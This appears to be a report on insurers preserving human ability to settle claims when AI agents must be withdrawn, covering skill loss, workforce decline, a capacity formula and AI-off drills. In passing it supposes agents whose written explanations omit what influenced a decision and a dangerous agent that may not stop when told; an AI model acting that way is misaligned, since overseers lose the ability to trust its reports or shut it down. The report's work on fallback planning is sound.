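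By then almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and the NNSA had kept few records, according to a Government Accountability Office report quoted by Fox News. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes...* recounts that engineers had to reconstruct the process from historical records and needed a new facility. They developed a tentative process in March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The NNSA made the project a major priority that September, and that effort failed too. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, it took another year and $69 million to find a method that worked.

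One explanation, from the popular website Historic Mysteries, is that the new process removed an important impurity that the original material had contained. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which comments on an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's journal, also points to an impurity. If this is right, the engineers failed because they cleaned the material more thoroughly than their predecessors had. Better record-keeping might not have helped, since people rarely write down a condition they don't know matters.

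Some observers find the episode less alarming. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers such difficulties normal when starting to produce a complex material, and reports that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argues that the agency only needed to give the work some priority. So the loss was reversible, but reversing it took about eight years, including time for the new facility.

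Workers at Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that the records still help its staff make better-informed decisions. But Los Alamos also trains people in weapons work, so its experience doesn't show that records alone would be enough.

A claims department may have an equivalent of the impurity. Suppose its handlers always phoned the garage to check the bank details before paying a large repair bill. During those calls they also heard about repairs the garage had not yet done. The manual lists only the bank check, which the insurer has since automated. A handler who went back to following the manual exactly would pay for unfinished repairs.

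### What changes when AI agents run the process

The accountants could work out what their old software had done because it produced the same form from the same figures every time. An AI agent's procedure is harder to reconstruct. Part of it is in the *prompt*, the written instructions the insurer gives the model. Another part is in the configuration settings, such as which systems the agent may open and the payment above which it must ask a person. The rest comes from the model's training, which nobody at the insurer can read. If the prompt tells the agent to question "unreasonable" repair bills, for example, the model decides what counts as unreasonable.

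Staff also learn less from exceptions that agents settle than from those they settle themselves. A handler who receives a claim without an invoice might ask a colleague what to do, and then both know the answer. An agent settles the claim without asking anyone. Its log may record the payment without the reason, and any explanation the model writes may leave out something that influenced the decision. After two years, thousands of these small decisions make up the insurer's real practice, and handlers who returned to the written manual would treat similar customers differently from the way the agents had.

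Joona Ruissalo, one of the researchers on the accounting case, warns of a related danger with language models in an interview by Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*. Staff keep reusing a prompt that someone checked long ago and gradually stop thinking about the task. If the supplier then replaces the model and the prompt no longer gives the right answer, the staff may have lost the skill to correct it. Ruissalo does not report a case of this happening.

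AI agents can leave an insurer with better records than its claims handlers did, if it keeps both the prompts and the logs. The old procedures were mostly in handlers' heads, whereas a prompt can be stored and compared with earlier versions, and a log can cover every claim. But a prompt leaves out whatever the model already knows or can infer, such as how to tell a cracked pipe from a leaking joint. It also leaves out things that only people need to know, such as which screen to open or whom to phone.

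The table shows what an insurer might save while the agents are still running.

| What handlers would need to know | Where it may be now | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and payment limits | Prompts and configuration | Dated copies, with the reason for each change |
| How to judge unclear claims | The model's behaviour | Closed claims with the evidence, the decision and a handler's own reasons |
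| Exceptions | Logs, if the insurer keeps them | A monthly list that a handler has reviewed |
| Monthly and yearly duties | Scheduled tasks | A calendar, with instructions for each duty |
| Contacts outside the company | Messages that the agent sends | Names and telephone numbers that work |

A language model could cheaply turn this material into a draft manual. Someone who can settle claims would have to check the draft, preferably before anyone has reason to doubt the model that wrote it.

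Even a good manual teaches only part of the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish declarative knowledge, such as knowing what it means to write off an asset, from procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do it. The accountants had mainly lost procedural knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A handler can read in a manual that she should check whether a repair estimate is plausible, but she needs practice with real estimates before she can do it quickly.

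### Finding the gaps

An insurer can look for gaps in its documentation without switching the agents off. The quickest check is to ask staff where a particular number comes from. When a director at the accounting firm asked this, her staff replied that it came from the software's report. The insurer can take a few recent decision letters and ask a handler to explain each amount and each reason for refusal. If the handler can only say that the agent produced one of them, the insurer has found a gap.

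A slower check compares the agents' logs with the manual. Someone lists every action the agents took on a sample of claims, including the records they changed and the messages they sent. Any action without a matching instruction is a step that people would probably miss. At the accounting firm, this list would have exposed the depreciation entries before managers dismissed them as a luxury. An instruction that matches nothing in the logs may be obsolete, or it may describe a necessary step that nobody takes any more.

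A random sample of 60 claims has about a 95% chance of including an action that occurs in 5% of claims, but only about a 45% chance if the action occurs in 1% of claims. The insurer should therefore add some unusual kinds of claim. It should also go through a full year of scheduled tasks, because a random sample of claims would not include a report that the agents send to the regulator every December.

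The insurer can then ask a handler to settle several closed claims again, using only the manual and ordinary software. She notes every point where she has to guess, ask someone or look at the agent's settings. The manual's author is the wrong choice for this test, because he will fill gaps from memory without noticing. The test is meant to produce a list of corrections, so her speed does not matter. Measuring the whole team's performance requires an AI-off drill, a planned period of work with the AI switched off.

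People outside an insurer may know about steps that its own staff have forgotten. At the accounting firm, clients and the tax agency spotted the mismatch. The insurer could ask its auditors, its reinsurers and the garages it pays what they receive from the agents, and when.

The gaps will return unless somebody maintains the manual. One simple rule is that anyone who changes a prompt must update the matching instruction for people the same day. Ruissalo also suggests workshops on unusual cases, regular audits in which staff justify an output, and training without automation. These ideas are reasonable, but the 2023 paper leaves the question of whether such measures prevent skill loss to future research.

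### Taking back outsourced work

Long before they had AI agents, companies were paying other companies to do work they had once done themselves (*outsourcing*). Sometimes they took the work back, which researchers call *backsourcing*. With both outsourcing and AI agents, the organisation's staff stop practising the work, and knowledge of it moves to a supplier.

Other companies had outsourced their accounts to the accounting firm. A client taking its accounts back in 2016 would have found that the firm's staff could no longer do part of the work properly. The people who could worked for the firm's software supplier. After the firm stopped using the supplier's product, it had to buy time from the supplier's consultants. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that an organisation in this position loses control over its own operations while its supplier gains bargaining power.

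Taking work back can be much easier when the people who do it come too. In 2002 the American bank JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its computing, and about 4,000 people moved from the bank to IBM. After merging with Bank One, which preferred to run its own technology, JPMorgan Chase cancelled the contract in 2004 and arranged to take back about 4,000 people. They had been doing the work throughout, and the bank had acquired managers who knew how to run such systems in-house, advantages that few organisations taking back outsourced work are likely to have.

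The next table compares this case with the other two. Fogbank shows what happens when hardly anyone who knew the work remains, although it was never outsourced in this sense.

| Work taken back | What had happened to the people | Main sources of knowledge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase's computing | Moved to the contractor and kept working | The same people | Months to begin the staff's return |
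| Fixed-asset accounting | Most stayed but were out of practice, and the key user left | Old records, courses and the supplier's consultants | About two years until skills were clearly improving |
| Fogbank | Almost all had retired or left | Historical records and repeated trials | About eight years |

The work differed too much for these recovery times to serve as estimates for claims handling. Fogbank also needed a new facility, while the accountants needed only spreadsheets. Still, recovery took longest where the fewest experienced people were left, as one would expect if continued practice matters most.

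Costs are harder to compare, because the $69 million for Fogbank covers only the last stretch of work and the accounting firm's largest expense was probably its own staff's time. An insurer estimating the cost of taking work back should therefore count the hours its staff would spend relearning it and correcting mistakes, as well as consultants' fees.

### Whether anyone at the supplier has done the work

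The comparison with outsourcing is least reliable when it comes to the supplier's staff. A company that handles an insurer's claims employs people who settle claims, and the insurer can hire some of them or pay them to train its own staff. Under British regulations from 2006, employees whose main job was to serve a client generally transfer to that client when it takes the service back.

The company that supplies an insurer's AI model may employ nobody who has ever settled a claim. Its engineers can explain how to connect the model to the insurer's systems, and perhaps why it behaves oddly, but they can't teach a handler how to assess damage from a burst pipe.

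Many organisations will buy their agents from a specialist company that builds on someone else's model, and such a company may more closely resemble the accounting firm's software supplier. That supplier rescued the firm because it employed consultants who understood fixed assets as well as software. Before signing a contract with a specialist, an insurer could ask how many of its employees have settled claims by hand in the past year, and what their time would cost if the service stopped.

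An insurer may not get even this help when an AI proves unsafe. The accounting firm was changing its software by choice, so its supplier's consultants were available. If a fault in an AI model forced many insurers to withdraw the same agent in the same week, they would all need the same few experts. They also could not use a contract's transition period, since they would have to switch the agent off at once.

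AI has one advantage over a contractor, whose best people may resign. An insurer can question a model thousands of times about past claims and save the answers. Staff could also use a withdrawn agent as a reference, running it on closed files with no access to live payments, much as the accountants consulted their old installation. But the insurer would have to treat its answers with suspicion, and could not run it at all if the provider had shut it down. The insurer should therefore have anything it wants to learn from the agent in its own files before the provider shuts it down.

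Recovering lost skills also depends on the rest of the industry. The accountants could take courses because their profession still taught the work, and some Finnish companies still did it by hand. If most insurers give their claims to agents, experienced outsiders will become scarce, contractors' staff may only have experience approving an agent's decisions, and colleges may stop teaching the subject. An insurer that plans to rely on hired experts should check every year that it can still find them.

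An insurer can't preserve all its old knowledge, and much of it is probably not worth the expense. Esko Penttinen, who also worked on the accounting study, told Athow that it is hard to decide which skills a company can do without, because one that seems redundant now may be needed later. He recommends thinking through particular events, such as a tool suddenly becoming unavailable. The insurer can start with the urgent claims that its fallback has to cover. For each step in handling them, it can name an employee who has recently done the step by hand and someone outside the company who could teach it. If it can name neither, it should have a handler practise that step now, while the agents are still there to do the rest.

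## Counting the people left and calculating what they could do

An insurer can know who understands each step of the work without knowing how many claims its staff could settle manually. One handler who understands burst pipes can teach the others, but she can't settle a week's claims alone after a hard frost. Fallback capacity depends heavily on how many trained people remain, and that number can fall for years without anyone deciding to reduce it.

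### How the workforce shrinks

Layoffs are the easiest loss of staff to see. WPXI's *Companies that eliminated positions because of AI now looking to rehire employees* (2026) cites an outplacement firm's count of nearly 90,000 US job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 by early summer. Such attributions are hard to check, because a company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders that the research company Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount as they moved to AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*.

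A team also shrinks when its employer stops replacing people who leave. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, describes a survey in which 9% of employers said AI had fully replaced certain roles and 45% said it had partly reduced their need for new hires. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* that India's top IT companies added only 17 employees, net of departures, in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. They see this as a sign that demand for beginners is contracting sharply, although a business slowdown could also explain it.

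If 15% of a team leaves each year and the employer replaces none of them, the team loses 28% of its people in two years and half of them in a little over four. This can happen without anyone approving a redundancy plan, so the person responsible for the fallback may never hear of it.

Other handlers stay with the company but move to different work, such as sales. They are the easiest to get back because the insurer still employs them. But after a year or two, the sales department will rely on them, so the insurer should count them towards the fallback only if their new manager has agreed in advance to release them. It should also assume they are out of practice.

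Managers can easily overlook a shrinking team while the agents keep settling claims. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) calls this "capability masking", where managers see the output and assume that the ability behind it has been replaced too. The paper synthesises other research and has no measurements of its own. An insurer could guard against this mistake with little effort by reporting every month how many claims it settled and how many people could settle claims without the agents.

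### Fewer juniors

Today's junior handlers will be the experienced ones in five years. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford University studied whether employers are hiring fewer of them. They used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 / 110 ≈ 81%).

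Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers in the data had been hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but had not been dismissing them any faster than before. An insurer that follows this pattern keeps its fallback team for now but stops training its replacements.

The estimate is uncertain. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 when the researchers adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. They can't tell whether this weakens the evidence that AI had an effect, because if language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points, and possibly zero, in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not proof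 that AI caused the decline.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They argue that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so employers prefer people who already know the job. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with (a rank correlation of 0.77), so a study that leaves out remote work may attribute its effects to AI.

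Lambert and Schindler found that remote work and AI, each considered alone, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 in high-exposure occupations relative to low-exposure ones. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Their conclusions cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and don't rule out larger effects of AI elsewhere.

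Researchers at the Federal Reserve also estimate that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, Fortune (2026) reports. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University (2026). Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

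Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that allowing for remote work reduces their 18-point gap only to about 15, and that the same pattern appears in jobs people can't do from home. They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of hires. The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority largely by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and judged it by age. Neither side has settled how much of the decline is due to AI.

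An insurer assessing its fallback needs to know the cause less than it needs its own count of recruits who have learned to settle claims by hand. The 19% figure can't be used in that count because it compares one age group across many occupations. But the cause does affect the remedy. If remote work is partly to blame, seating trainees next to experienced handlers would help even if the insurer keeps its AI agents.

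Some employers have noticed the problem. The US staffing firm Robert Half reports in *The AI hiring paradox* that 35% of the hiring managers it surveyed were putting more emphasis on experienced people over beginners. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, and its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, warned that without such hires the company would have no pipeline in three to five years.

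### Employers that brought people back

A small team would matter less if an insurer could quickly rehire the people it let go. Several well-known employers have reversed course after relying on AI.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, had promoted its AI assistant as doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs, according to the Associated Press' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Klarna still uses AI for routine queries, People Matters reports.

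Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts. A spokesperson said the bank had not adequately considered all relevant business considerations in its assessment and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant", International Business Times UK reports.

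Ford hired, promoted or rehired 350 experienced engineers over three years, after automated systems failed to solve its quality problems. The case is often described as the rehiring of 350 engineers, but that number also includes new hires and promotions. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had not paid enough attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers, which is different from dismissing them because of AI. The engineers have since overhauled the AI tools, according to Quartz (2026), and a Ford spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI was an important part of the company's quality gains.

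The most widely quoted survey is also from Robert Half, which asked about 2,000 US hiring managers whether their organisations had restored roles they had cut because of AI or automation. The result was 32%, but reports disagree about which group this is a share of. People Matters reports it as a share of all the managers surveyed. Robert Half's operational president, Dawn Fay, told WPXI that it was a share of those who had eliminated positions after adopting AI, and Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* says the same. Fay's version is more plausible, because the People Matters version would require at least 32% of all employers to have already cut jobs because of AI.

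Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, found the same 32% among organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*. Both companies benefit commercially when employers worry that they have cut too many jobs. An insurer also can't tell from the percentages how many jobs came back, since an employer that cut 50 roles and restored one may count the same as one that restored all 50.

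Few laid-off employees seem to return to their former employer. The analytics company Visier found that 5.3% had done so in its data, which covered 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, according to InfoCity's *Компании стали возвращать уволенных из-за ИИ сотрудников* (2025). This doesn't contradict the surveys, because an employer can restore a role and fill it with someone new. But an insurer that expects its former handlers to come back may find that few do.

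These reversals are weak evidence of how an urgent rollback would go. The employers brought people back because the AI had underperformed, not because it was unsafe, and they could recruit at their own pace. Klarna and Ford kept using AI while they recruited, and Klarna never had to switch all its customer service back to people at once. Commonwealth Bank acted faster, but it was restoring 45 jobs it had cut less than two months earlier, so its staff had had little time to forget the work. Its announcement covered the jobs but not the voice bot.

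The public cases also leave out employers that tried to rebuild a team and failed, or quietly gave up. The Associated Press notes that companies don't always publicise their reversals, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that there is no reliable national count of workers who lost their jobs to chatbots and later got them back.

An insurer can still learn something from them about recruitment. Ford recruited 350 engineers over three years, or about ten a month, and it is a very large company that was in no emergency. Former staff may also be expensive. In a 2026 survey for SHL, which develops employment tests, only 6.6% of US workers said they would refuse to return to a former employer under any circumstances, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise. This survey needs particular caution because nearly one in five respondents said that AI had cost them their job and that the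 employer had then asked them back. Across the US workforce that would be more than 30 million people, which is hardly possible given the 90,000 announced cuts.

### Calculating fallback capacity

An insurer can estimate its fallback capacity by comparing its present staff with the team that did the work before the agents arrived:

Fallback capacity = (P × O × K) ÷ V

P is the number of trained people left divided by the size of the original team. O is how much each of them can now do to an acceptable standard, compared with before. K is the share of cases whose steps they still know. V is today's volume of work divided by the volume before the agents were deployed.

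In an example with invented numbers, a larger insurer had 100 handlers settling all its claims. When it deployed the agents, it kept 40 handlers to check payments and deal with exceptions. Each year 15% of those remaining left, and it replaced none of them. After two years it had 40 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 28.9 handlers, so P is 0.289.

The insurer estimates that each handler would settle claims at 80% of the old rate, so O is 0.8. This is higher than the 0.7 that the microsurgery results would imply, because these handlers are experienced. The insurer also compares the agents' logs with its manual and finds that handlers still know the steps for 90% of claims. Claim volume has grown by 20%, so V is 1.2.

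(0.289 × 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ 1.2 = 0.173

The 40 handlers could settle about 17% of current claims, so this insurer would fail the fallback requirement set out earlier, which was 30% within one working day. A manager who looked only at headcount might have expected the handlers to cover 40% of the work.

The same numbers give an estimate of restoration time. Suppose the insurer withdraws its agents and wants to settle 60% of claims. Because volume has grown, 60% of today's work would take 72 of the original handlers. The remaining handlers can do the work of 28.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 20.8 original handlers, which leaves a gap of 51.2. If each recruit does 0.7 of an original handler's work, the insurer must hire 74 people (51.2 ÷ 0.7 = 73.1, rounded up). At 15 hires a month, recruitment takes about five months, and the last group then needs two months' training, so restoration takes about seven months.

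If each month's recruits start at the end of the month, the insurer can handle 17% of incoming claims for three months, and that share then rises by about nine percentage points a month. By the end of the seventh month, the backlog of unsettled claims equals nearly five months of incoming claims.

Reaching even 30% would take 22 hires and about three and a half months, and reaching 100% would take 142 hires and nearly a year. The earlier requirement allowed three months.

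Training would also slow the insurer down at first. With 15 recruits a month and two months' training, 30 people are learning at any time. If one experienced handler can teach five of them, six of the 29 remaining handlers have to stop settling claims, and capacity falls from 17% to about 14%.

### Which inputs matter most

The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so reducing P, O or K by a tenth reduces capacity by a tenth. The input that matters most is therefore the one that can realistically change by the largest percentage. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others constant.

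| Input | In the example | Worse value | Capacity | Better value | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers kept, out of 100 | 40 | 20 | 9% | 60 | 26% |
| Handlers leaving each year | 15% | 30% | 12% | 5% | 22% |
| Output compared with before | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 1.0 | 22% |
| Share of cases whose steps they know | 0.9 | 0.7 | 13% | 1.0 | 19% |
| Growth in volume | 20% | 50% | 14% | None | 21% |

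The number of handlers kept matters most here, and it limits how much anything else can help. Even if the 28.9 handlers had lost no skill and had a perfect manual, they could settle only 24% of claims. The insurer would also have reached 24% if it had replaced the six or so people who left each year with recruits who learned to work by hand as well as the others. Training and documentation add more percentage points when an insurer has kept most of its team.

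Restoration time depends on different inputs.

| Change to the example | Hires needed | Months to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 6.9 |
| 30 hires a month | 74 | 4.5 |
| 10 hires a month, about Ford's pace | 74 | 9.4 |
| Four months' training | 74 | 8.9 |
| Each recruit does half a former handler's work | 103 | 8.9 |
| 60 handlers kept | 59 | 5.9 |
| No growth in volume | 56 | 5.7 |

Keeping 20 more handlers raises first-day capacity from 17% to 26% but brings the 60% target forward by only a month. Hiring twice as fast brings the target forward by about two and a half months but doesn't change first-day capacity. A contract with a recruitment agency therefore can't make up for a very small team when families need a hotel that night. The hiring rate is also the input the insurer controls least, because other insurers may be competing for the same people.

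### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats handlers as interchangeable. If none of the 28.9 can assess a house fire, capacity for house fires is zero. An insurer should calculate capacity separately for each kind of claim the fallback must cover, and check for steps that depend on one or two people, such as approving large payments.

The formula also treats its inputs as independent when they aren't. The best handlers may find other jobs most easily, so a team that has lost many people may also have lost its best ones, just as the accounting firm lost its key user. The formula would then overestimate the team's capacity. But a handler who doesn't know a step works more slowly, so an insurer could count the same weakness in both O and K and underestimate its capacity. It can avoid this by measuring O only on claims whose steps the handlers know.

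The formula leaves out access to the claims systems, without which capacity is zero. It also doesn't account for other duties, and handlers who supervise agents in another part of the business can't all leave that work. Part-time staff should count in proportion to their hours.

The result applies only to the first weeks. Handlers will get faster as they relearn the work, which could soon raise O above 0.8, but they may also tire after a month of overtime. With 15% of staff leaving each year, the insurer would lose two or three of its 28.9 handlers during the seven months, and it would have to replace any recruits who left.

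An insurer should measure claim volume in hours of manual work, because both the number and the type of claims may have changed since it deployed agents. Agents make claims cheaper to process, so the insurer may have taken on customers it could never have served by hand. If it now covers more houses and fewer phones, 20% more claims may mean 50% more work. Other employers have also had to account for growth. In Robert Half's survey of Canadian hiring managers, 38% of those who had restored positions said that business demand had increased and they needed more capacity, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

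Most of the inputs will be estimates, and multiplying them compounds their errors. Suppose the insurer thinks it has between 24 and 34 available handlers, with O between 0.6 and 0.9, K between 0.8 and 0.95, and volume growth between 10% and 30%. Its capacity could be from 9% to 26%. That whole range is below the 30% requirement, so the insurer already knows it needs more people. If the range were 20% to 45%, it couldn't tell whether its fallback was adequate without measuring how many claims its handlers can actually settle.

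## Testing the fallback with the AI switched off

An insurer can run a drill with the AI switched off to find out how many claims its handlers can settle by hand. A written fallback plan is much weaker evidence, because its author has to assume most of what a drill would test. The plan may list nine handlers and their phone numbers, but it won't show whether their logins still work, whether they remember the steps, or how long a claim now takes them.

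Plans also fail in unforeseen ways. In May 2021 Ireland's public health service shut down its computers after a cyberattack. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) reports that the service's backup systems held only basic patient data from the previous 7 to 15 days, and that this data soon became useless. Recovery took more than four months.

### Running an AI-off drill

The organisation first chooses which work to test and for how long, and it can take both from its fallback requirement. An insurer's first drill might last an afternoon, which is long enough to find expired passwords and missing phone numbers. The insurer needs at least a week to learn how fast the team works once those problems are fixed.

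If the insurer switched off every agent for a week, most of its customers would have to wait. It can avoid this by running two kinds of drill. A full shutdown of a few hours shows what else stops working when the agents do. In a longer drill, handlers settle all the urgent claims while the agents continue with the rest. This measures the team's capacity but can hide a dependency, because the agents still supply data to other systems.

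The next step is to remove every AI component, some of which are hard to find. The claims agents are obvious, but AI may also transcribe phone calls, read scanned invoices, score claims for fraud or sort the inbox, often inside software from another supplier. Handlers may also be using a chatbot on their own phones.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and counterparts in six countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants, that add AI to *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, to have suppliers disclose any AI in a product, and to agree on conditions under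 which the operator can switch it off.

An insurer can do the same. It can also block its connections to AI providers for an hour and see what breaks, although this will miss any AI that a supplier runs on its own servers. If the insurer can't switch a component off, it should record that as a finding of the drill.

Cyberattacks on hospitals have exposed unexpected dependencies. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because staff could no longer verify from digital records that their instruments were sterile. On social media, hospital staff reported failures of door access, paging and networked laboratory fridges for blood products. An inventory based only on what people think of as the records system would have missed all of these.

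Before the drill starts, the insurer has to decide what would make it stop the drill, because real customers are waiting. It might stop if an emergency caller waits more than ten minutes, if a checker finds three wrong refusals in one day, or if a storm is forecast. It should name the person who makes that call, preferably someone whose manager won't judge them on whether the drill succeeds. If the drill reaches a limit, the insurer still learns how long its fallback lasted. Before the agents resume, someone has to add the handlers' payments to the agents' records.

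The drill should use whoever is on the rota, including recent recruits. Observers take notes but don't help. Handlers must not see the agents' suggested decisions.

Four measurements matter most:

- **Restoration time.** The clock starts when the agents go off, not when the team is ready.
- **Volume.** The insurer records claims settled, by type, and the hours people worked, including overtime.
- **Errors.** An experienced handler who took no part in the drill rechecks the decisions and looks for skipped steps, such as a letter nobody sent.
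- **Indispensable people.** Observers log each request for help and who answered it. The insurer can then repeat part of the drill without that person.

The insurer could speed up the recheck by running the agents on the same claims afterwards and examining only those where the agents and the handlers disagreed. But this would miss errors that both made, and faults in the agents are one reason the insurer might need the fallback.

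### A proposal for 72 hours without AI

A 2026 proposal would turn this kind of drill into a general test. Institutions would have to prove that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, with error rates inside agreed limits. They would also track how quickly staff regained safe manual control and what share had taken part in a drill. Its worked example is a chemical plant where AI advises on or adjusts the controls.

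Operators would switch the AI off or let it only give advice if its input data were corrupted, its adjustments became unstable, or the process came close to the pressure or temperature that triggers the plant's automatic safety shutdown. A person's judgement would also be enough, for example if the AI's recommendations conflicted with what operators could see for themselves, or if security staff suspected tampering.

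The proposal assigns these decisions to people already on shift. The operator at the control desk could declare an emergency without waiting for a specialist AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off and whether to shut the process down. Security staff would investigate the AI but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

The AI would return in stages. Engineers would first find the cause of the fault, check the data and the model, and obtain formal approval. The AI would then make recommendations while people ran the plant and compared their decisions with the AI's. It would regain control only after this trial period.

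A tired operator may follow a suspect AI's advice, so an insurer that doubts an agent's judgement would do better to switch the agent off completely. When the insurer brings the agent back, it can hide the agent's answers until the handlers have recorded theirs, so that the two sets can be compared fairly.

The proposal gives an invented example of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. AI has helped to run the column for three years. Staff expect to steady it by hand within 15 to 30 minutes, but they need considerably longer, and a junior operator realises that they have never run it without the AI. The example shows the kind of problem that a drill might find, but it isn't evidence that chemical plants have this problem or of how long operators would take.

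The 72-hour figure is also a proposal, not a measured threshold. There is no evidence that an institution that lasts three days will last three weeks, or that one that fails on the second day is unsafe. Three days is longer than the AI and Microsoft outages of autumn 2026 but much shorter than the 18-day suspension of Fable 5. A claims team could probably get through three days on overtime alone. The insurer requires its fallback to last four weeks, so a 72-hour test would leave most of that requirement untested.

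### What people managed when their computers failed

Cyberattacks on ordinary software have forced some organisations to work by hand for much longer than 72 hours. On 19 March 2019 hackers attacked the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company halted some production and switched other units to manual operation, Claims Journal (2019) reported. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), staff took manuals out of filing cabinets, called in retired employees and did everything by hand for weeks. The attack did not directly affect the systems that control the machinery.

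This worked much better in some units than in others. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) reports that after a week most of the company was running at normal capacity. Extruded Solutions, which makes products by pressing aluminium through a die, had reached 70–80%, but its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, which the company's average output would not have shown. Two days later Building Systems was at 40–50%, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019).

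By 5 April most production was back to normal or close to it, but Hydro's reporting, billing and invoicing were still running late, according to Claims Journal. Output figures also don't measure the effort involved. Hydro later described its methods as "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures", but its updates did not report how many extra hours people worked.

Ukraine's electricity companies recovered much faster. On 23 December 2015 attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional companies, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Field staff went to the substations, switched them to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. All services were back within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, which warned that companies more reliant on automation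 might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) notes that the companies were still operating under constraints about two months later.

After the attack, CISA advised operators to rehearse their contingency plans on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This is good advice for an AI drill too, because an insurer that withdraws an agent for behaving dangerously can't rely on the agent to stop when told. The drill should therefore include cancelling the agent's passwords and its permission to make payments, then checking that it can no longer act.

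Hospitals are a closer match for claims departments, because they too depend on records and face a steady flow of cases. Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel, lost access to all its computers on 13 October 2021. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024), in *When all computers shut down*, compared the following eight weeks with the same period in 2019.

| Weekly average | 2019 | 2021, after the attack |
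|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | 2,480 | 2,084 |
| Operations | 243 | 143 |
| Share of beds occupied | 83% | 64% |
| Births | 86 | 79 |
| Heart catheterisations | 27 | 28 |

The changes in births and heart catheterisations could be due to chance. The other falls don't directly measure what staff could manage by hand, because the hospital postponed planned operations and sent complicated cases elsewhere, and ambulances took some milder injuries to other hospitals. The pandemic may also have affected the 2021 figures. The hospital put senior doctors in charge of deciding who needed tests and admission, which suggests that working without computers required more experienced judgement as well as more time.

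In Ireland many staff had never kept paper records, so more experienced colleagues had to teach them. Radiotherapy staff couldn't identify their current patients to tell them not to come in, and some clinicians reconstructed high-dose treatments from memory. One participant described working days of more than 16 hours. Services that still used paper noticed little difference. This evidence comes from focus groups with 36 staff several months after the attack, so it describes their experience well but does not measure how many mistakes they made.

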